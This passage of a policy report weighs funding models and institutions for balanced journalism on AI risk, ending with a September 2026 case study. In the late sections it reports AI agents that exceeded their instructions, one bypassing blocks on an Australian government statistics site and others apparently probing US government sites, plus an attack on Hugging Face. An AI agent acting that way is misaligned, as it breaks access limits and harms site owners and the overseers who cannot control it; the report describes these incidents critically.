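| Pooled fund | Closed to a single donor, open to the fund's managers | Closed to a single donor, open to the fund's managers | Needs a firewall |
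| Cap on each donor's share | Weaker influence | Weaker influence | Weaker influence |
| Selection by working journalists | Open | Mostly closed | Needs a firewall |
| Public money shared out by formula | Closed | Closed | Closed if the government can't change the formula at will |

Disclosure doesn't stop funders from influencing coverage, but it lets readers judge for themselves. The Tarbell Center names everyone who gives it more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Amuse on X reports that Crosson requires host outlets to disclose the support on fellows' author pages, which few readers of a story will open. Report for America also places reporters in newsrooms, but its *Fundraising Guidelines* promise the names of donors of $5,000 or more only on request and allow donors to stay anonymous.

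A disclosure note in each story is better but can still leave out shared funding. According to Amuse on X, two fellows at different outlets quoted the same expert on Huang, and the expert's employer has the same two large donors as the Center. One of the fellows disclosed her fellowship in her article but not the expert's funding. Outlets may also disclose late. NBC acted after OpenAI complained. The Daily Beast's *Ultra-Elitist News Website Admits Secretly Paying MAGA Stars* reports that Semafor updated 11 articles and newsletters in November 2026 to disclose payments to political consultants, after court filings had revealed them.

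In a pooled fund, several donors give money to managers who choose the recipients. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes one such fund, which gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 for training and supporting journalists who report on AI. Pooling stops one foundation from picking a favourite reporter. It does little to make the choice of topics more neutral if the donors already agree on what matters, for example if they all worry about extinction.

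A cap on each donor's share of income limits how much a recipient can lose by offending one donor. The London Science Media Centre caps most donors at 5 per cent of its income. The Tarbell Center would have to change drastically to adopt that rule, because it would need at least 20 donors, even if all gave equal amounts. Manifund lists 11, and two of them gave $100 or less. Rich donors to AI safety are also scarce. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to the field in 2025, while Longview Philanthropy donated $60 million. In September 2026 Tarbell returned $28,650 raised through Manifund because it objected to someone Manifund had hired. Refusing Coefficient Giving's money would be a much harder test of its independence.

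Working journalists can choose fellows or grant winners for their skill, and they have a professional reason to reject propaganda. But they can choose only from the people who apply, and a call for applicants who worry about AI risk will put others off. Panel members can also have interests of their own. Newton sits on the panel that judges the Tarbell Center's individual reporting grants, according to Amuse on X, and his new show received the Center's first large grant. The two programmes are separate, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but a panel with no ties to the Center would avoid the appearance of it.

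Public money can remove more of the ways a funder could influence coverage if officials have no discretion over who gets it. Lenfest Institute's *What works best for AI experimentation in newsrooms* explains that the California Civic Media Program awards grants of up to $250,000 based on how many journalists a newsroom employs, adjusted for need. Nobody judges the newsroom's opinions or stories. But the grants aren't reserved for AI coverage, so an editor can spend the money on other subjects, such as sport.

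Governments can also withdraw their funding. The US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion for public broadcasting, costing some 115 stations more than 30 per cent of their budgets, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Foundations Commit $36 Million to Protect Public Media in Communities*. NPR, whose programmes many public stations carry, now takes money from the Tarbell Center. Pew Research Center's *McClatchy turns to AI after local newspaper layoffs* notes that hundreds of thousands of Czechs protested against a plan to overhaul public media funding, while Canada's proposed budget would make support for local news permanent. Permanent funding would protect newsrooms better, because a government would have to withdraw it openly.

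Subscriptions free a reporter from donors if enough readers will pay. The newsletter Understanding AI employed the reporter Kai Williams with funding from the Tarbell Center, then began paying him from subscriptions, as it announced in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. The Center could no longer end his job by withdrawing its money, but it had helped to choose him, and the newsletter now depends on readers interested enough in AI to pay for news about it.

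## Which institutions would support balanced coverage of AI risk?

Grants, courses and fellowships help individual reporters for a limited time. A lasting institution could keep contacts and background material ready between bursts of AI news. Reformers can choose from five designs: a science media centre with a permanent AI desk, a regular scientific assessment that journalists can cite, a standing network of journalists, an observatory that measures coverage, and a press council or industry code with rules about AI claims.

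The AI desk looks the most useful because it could reach reporters before they publish and would only need to be added to existing centres. Scientific assessments also already exist, but they come out too slowly for breaking news. The other three would mostly improve later stories rather than the current one.

### An AI desk at a science media centre

Science media centres send reporters quotable comments from researchers while a story is breaking. The London centre did this on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI held back a new model because of safety concerns. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford explained that asking a system to achieve a goal doesn't authorise it to do whatever might help. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the information released so far didn't show how likely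 the model was to cause harm.

The contributors disagreed about what should happen next. Barez saw momentum for a slowdown. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that slowing down wasn't the point and that governments should set enforceable limits. Baronchelli wanted companies to deploy such systems more slowly while research continued. Reporters therefore got a range of opinion on policy without having to look for someone who disagreed. But the views they receive depend on who answers the centre's emails that day. All three contributors welcomed OpenAI's decision, and none asked whether the company might benefit from the publicity, as one scientist had in the centre's roundup on the Hugging Face attack.

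Permanent staff could reduce that dependence. They would already know which researchers think extinction is likely, which think the idea is nonsense, and which study security or labour law instead, and they could look for whoever was missing. They could also revisit old stories. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack was much larger and more severe than the first accounts suggested, so anyone who commented on those accounts was working from incomplete facts. The German centre comes closest to having such staff, as it employs an editor for digital affairs and technology.

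The case for a desk rests mainly on the Cardiff studies, which found that journalists closely follow the wording they receive. Those studies looked at health news, so applying them to AI is an inference. A desk could also make coverage worse. If two or three people choose most of the experts whom reporters hear from, their contacts and their funders' interests will shape the coverage. Even the wording of a question can tilt the answers. Barez was asked whether companies and governments should consider slowing down "or is there too much dystopian narrative?", although both could be true.

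### Scientific assessments that reporters can cite

In a scientific assessment, a panel of experts reviews the research and periodically publishes its conclusions. A reporter can then compare a source's claim with the panel's conclusions, as climate reporters do with the reports of the UN's climate panel. Two bodies now produce such assessments for AI.

Thirty countries commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the first edition, published in January 2025. His team issued an update that October and a second edition on 3 February 2026. The United States declined to support the second edition.

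The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve for three years. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's *Preliminary Report* went to all 193 member states at the start of July. The panel plans a fuller report in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

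Ressa said that the UN panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The International AI Safety Report instead described future progress as anything from slow to extremely rapid, which showed readers how widely expert opinion varies. That approach suits extinction risk better, because under a strict consensus rule the panel could endorse neither Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent nor a sceptic's estimate of zero. Readers who found neither figure might wrongly conclude that scientists had rejected both.

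The launch of a cautious report can still produce dramatic quotes. Ressa summed up the panel's conclusions as "control is not guaranteed", and Bengio said that science couldn't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Both statements are true, but they would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in two or one in a million. A reporter who quotes them should add that the panel was describing a lack of assurance, not estimating a probability.

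Editors also decide which part of an assessment to lead with. *The National* led with AI outpacing science and regulation, while the Reuters story in *The Standard* gave the benefits and risks equal prominence in its headline. Both are fair summaries of the same document, but they would leave readers with different impressions.

The best evidence for this design comes from the experiment by Imundo and Rapp, whose participants gave climate contrarians less weight after reading how widely experts agree. An assessment could have the same effect on points where AI researchers agree. It would do little to answer the main question in September, whether other researchers shared Hubinger's fear, because a panel that reviews evidence doesn't count opinions. Reporters need a regular survey to answer that.

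Assessments are slow, and Ressa acknowledged that the field "changes faster than any of us can write about". The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the same month. A reporter who consulted the report in September would not have found the incident that most alarmed people. Short updates between editions, like the one in October 2025, would narrow the gap.

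Governments could also put pressure on the scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He thinks institutions that lose this balance also lose their authority. *The Standard* reported that the UN panel's members are independent of any government, institution or company. This protects them from direct instructions but doesn't make governments or newspapers pay attention.

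### A standing network of journalists

The Oxford Climate Journalism Network, which has since ended, shows what a standing network can offer journalists. The Reuters Institute's *About the Oxford Climate Journalism Network* lists a six-month online course for working journalists, programmes for senior editors, fellowships, and research into how audiences follow climate news. The network admitted reporters from any desk because it assumed that climate change affects sport and culture as well as science. The German journalists whom Braun and Eckert describe also wanted AI to be covered across newsroom desks, and asked for stronger networks between publishers.

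Each intake of the Oxford Climate Journalism Network had about 100 members. According to *Diego Arguedas Ortiz on our Oxford Climate Journalism Network in 2024-25*, the organisers began dividing them into groups of 10 to 12 that met monthly in 2025, and former members received a newsletter every fortnight. A network like this supports reporters inside the newsroom and, unlike a single course, gives them colleagues elsewhere to consult.

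The Reuters Institute ended the online course in January 2026, after teaching 800 journalists. OGN News, a trade site repeating another outlet's story, reported that the Institute would close the whole network. On its own page, the Institute announces only the end of the course and offers newsrooms tailored courses for a fee.

The network had relied on grants that its organisers had to renew. The European Climate Foundation paid for the first year. Talking Biz News reported that the Laudes Foundation then gave £435,000 to keep it going until the end of 2023. The two foundations shared the cost of the following year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Oxford Climate Journalism Network secures funding to continue operations into 2024*. If the £435,000 covered a year's costs, it came to about £2,200 for each of the 200 or so journalists who took the course that year, and it also paid for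 research and fellowships. That is cheap compared with a Tarbell fellow's salary. But the course lasted only about four years, less than half the time Climate Matters took to build up its broadcasts.

The evidence that networks improve coverage is mostly testimony. Members told the Reuters Institute that they found it reassuring to talk openly with others who were struggling with the same subject. An evaluation of a similar body, the Earth Journalism Network, surveyed 66 of the people the network had supported and interviewed 27 chosen for case studies, according to the Communication Initiative. That method can find examples of improved journalism, but it can't show how often journalism improves or whether it would have improved without the network.

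The Oxford organisers had the means to run a better test. 268 former members of their network, from 90 countries, took part in a University of Toronto study of climate journalists' mental health. Researchers could similarly ask members of an AI journalism network for their published stories and compare them with stories by people still waiting for a place.

An AI reporting network could build on the work of the Pulitzer Center, which has already trained thousands of journalists and appointed local trainers. Its organisers would have to decide what the network was for, and climate journalism is a poor guide. Covering Climate Now's *2024 Impact Report* describes a collaboration of more than 500 news outlets that exists to produce "more and better" coverage, on the grounds that an informed public is essential to ending the climate emergency. At a 2026 press briefing described in the group's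 *Climate in 2026*, the reporter and activist Bill McKibben accused President Trump of acting as a political arm of the oil industry.

A network of journalists covering AI with a mission like that would first have to decide whether AI is an emergency, which means taking a side in the dispute its members are supposed to report. A more modest aim, such as helping reporters question forecasts, would avoid this problem. But members who talk to one another every week may still all cover the subject from the same angle.

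### An observatory that measures coverage

An observatory would sample published AI stories every month, code them by fixed rules and release the results. The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder, led by Maxwell Boykoff, already publishes monthly counts of climate stories. Counting AI stories would be easy but not very useful, because a count doesn't show whether the stories are accurate. Coders could instead check whether stories give the details a forecast needs, such as the predicted event and the period it covers.

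Software could do some of this work, but Allaham and colleagues had trouble with GPT-4o's labels and with paywalls. An observatory would probably do better to subscribe to newspapers and have people label a few hundred of their stories a month.

Regularly measuring the quality of coverage doesn't reliably change what journalists do. There is no convincing evidence that Gary Schwitzer's grades for health stories or the scores that Media Doctor published in Australia improved reporting. British press releases did become more careful after the Cardiff team published its first study, but that may be a coincidence.

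How researchers present their results may matter. At the Research Clinic in Germany, Dominic Lammar of the Technical University of Munich showed journalists his findings on how their own media portray AI. Braun and Eckert write that his talk gave the group a starting point for examining its routines. An observatory that discussed its figures privately with editors might achieve more than one that published a league table, which editors can easily ignore.

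An observatory is most open to capture when it chooses what to measure. Scoring how frightening stories are would build one camp's complaint into the results. The observatory's staff could avoid this by scoring only whether a story reports its claims correctly.

### A press council or an industry code

A press council hears complaints that a newspaper has broken a shared code. Most British newspapers answer to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), though the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* have never joined. IPSO's code requires papers to "distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact", which would cover a newspaper that printed somebody's p(doom) as a scientific finding. Its clause on suicide requires journalists to avoid excessive detail about the method, so a press council can write rules for a single subject. A clause on AI might require newspapers to state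 who made any forecast of catastrophe, what event it covers and over what period.

Journalists' organisations have so far paid more attention to how newsrooms use AI than to how they cover it. One example is the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism (2023), organised by Reporters Without Borders and written by a commission chaired by Maria Ressa.

The best evidence for this design comes from guidelines on reporting suicide. It suggests that a rule alone isn't enough, because reporting seems to improve most where journalists cooperate. A clause that editors helped to write would be more likely to work than one that safety campaigners or AI companies had lobbied for.

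Press councils also depend on newspapers' consent. The United States had a National News Council from 1973, but the *New York Times* refused to cooperate, and the council closed in 1984. American newspapers and broadcasters led much of the coverage in September 2026, when the country had no national council to hear complaints about them.

An industry code would apply earlier, to what AI companies announce. The British pharmaceutical industry's code requires companies to be able to substantiate claims about their medicines and lets rivals complain. AI companies have the expertise to check one another's claims about performance, but they might be less keen to challenge claims that make the whole industry look powerful.

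A code could also set a deadline for disclosing incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that an OpenAI agent bypassed blocks on an Australian government statistics site on 18 June 2026. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government. Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reported that OpenAI has introduced its own framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents. Under a common code, someone other than OpenAI could judge whether the company had complied. Neither kind of code would apply to a former employee posting on X.

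### An illustration: September 2026

The table illustrates what each of the five institutions could plausibly have done if all of them had existed, with enough staff, when Jacob Coxon posted his warning on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time.

| Design | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI desk | Comments to British reporters from 9 am | Reactions to the chief executives' call for a slowdown | Comments on new incidents, corrections to old ones |
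| Scientific assessment | Reports from February and July, too old to cover the latest incidents | Nothing new | Perhaps a short update |
| Network of journalists | Advice from colleagues by message | A briefing with researchers who disagree | A discussion of what members got wrong |
| Observatory | Nothing | A first count of how stories reported Hubinger's estimate | A comparison of outlets |
| Press council | Only the influence of rules that editors already follow | Nothing | Complaints still open |

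On the first day, the AI desk would have mattered most. The Next Web had published its story before the London centre opened, but *Newsnight* didn't interview Geoffrey Hinton until that evening. The desk's staff would have had a whole working day to tell the programme that Hubinger's personal estimate was much higher than the median answer in the 2023 survey. Victoria Derbyshire could then have asked Hinton why he thought the higher figure reasonable. A producer in a journalists' network might have got the same question from a colleague.

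By Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei had published an essay urging companies and governments to "pace the frontier" and said that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to do the same. NPR reported that many AI researchers, "though not all", shared Coxon's concerns or a variation of them. That is accurate but vague, and a desk could have supplied survey figures instead. The UN panel's 40 scientists could hardly have agreed on a statement in four days. Bengio could have spoken for himself, but some journalists might then have reported his view as the panel's.

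Later stories were about particular incidents, which outsiders can check more easily. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites, and then paused training of its latest models. Arab News reported that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and the department said it had found no evidence of an impact on its website. A desk could have put reporters in touch with security researchers who could explain how to trace an agent to its maker.

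Australian officials gave reporters this sort of context. Albanese called the agent's intrusion into the Medicare statistics site "obviously unacceptable". His deputy, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The public could learn both how serious the behaviour was and how little damage it had done. The officials had an interest in reassuring people about a government website, but they also had facts about the incident. Nobody has comparable facts about extinction, so the same approach wouldn't work for Hubinger's forecast.

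A complaint to the press council would have moved much more slowly. IPSO normally gives a newspaper up to 28 days to settle a complaint before it investigates, so an investigation of a complaint made on 9 September might not have begun until October. But if a clause on forecasts had been in force for years, it might have affected the first day's stories, because editors would have been used to asking what event a forecast is about and what period it covers.

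### Who would judge the judges?

The most serious objection to these designs is that any body appointed to judge balance becomes a gatekeeper. Its members must decide which experts belong on the list or which omissions count as errors, and their own opinions about AI may influence those decisions.

Commentators who judged the September coverage on their own initiative disagreed about what was wrong with it. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" in an apparent campaign for regulatory capture, and praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, also attacked the press, but for running doomsday stories that hid the failure of American regulators. A safety researcher might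 have thought CBS played down the danger. If any of the three had run the observatory, the other two would have had reason to distrust its scores.

The objection applies more strongly to some designs than others. Editors can ignore a desk's comments or leave a network, but a newspaper that belongs to a press council may have to print the council's ruling. A desk could still become powerful if most reporters relied on it. Company press officers, editors and platforms' algorithms already act as gatekeepers, deciding which claims most people see, usually without explaining how.

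Supporters of these institutions can reply that several bodies with published methods would check one another's work. This has already worked on a small scale. Because Vicsek and colleagues published separate results for each newspaper, anyone can work out that their finding of mostly positive coverage depends on the *Wall Street Journal*. Allaham and colleagues reported how often their software was wrong, so readers know which of their comparisons to doubt. Bode's charge, in his second article, that the press told people software had gained human-level awareness is easier to test than a verdict like "hysterical", because a coder could count the stories that said so.

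Published methods won't help much if the bodies aren't independent of one another. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. He is an obvious choice for each role, but if the report and the panel agree, a reporter shouldn't count them as two separate opinions. A desk, a network and an observatory with the same large donor would raise a similar problem. So would five bodies that all relied on the 2023 survey, since they would agree with one another and all be out of date.

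Each body would therefore need to publish the records behind its conclusions. An AI desk could list the kinds of expert it approached as well as those who replied, an assessment panel could record the findings that narrowly missed consensus, and an observatory could release its coded stories for critics to score again. Checking these records would eventually expose a biased institution, but it would take weeks or months, so a reporter with an hour to write would still have to trust whichever institution replied.
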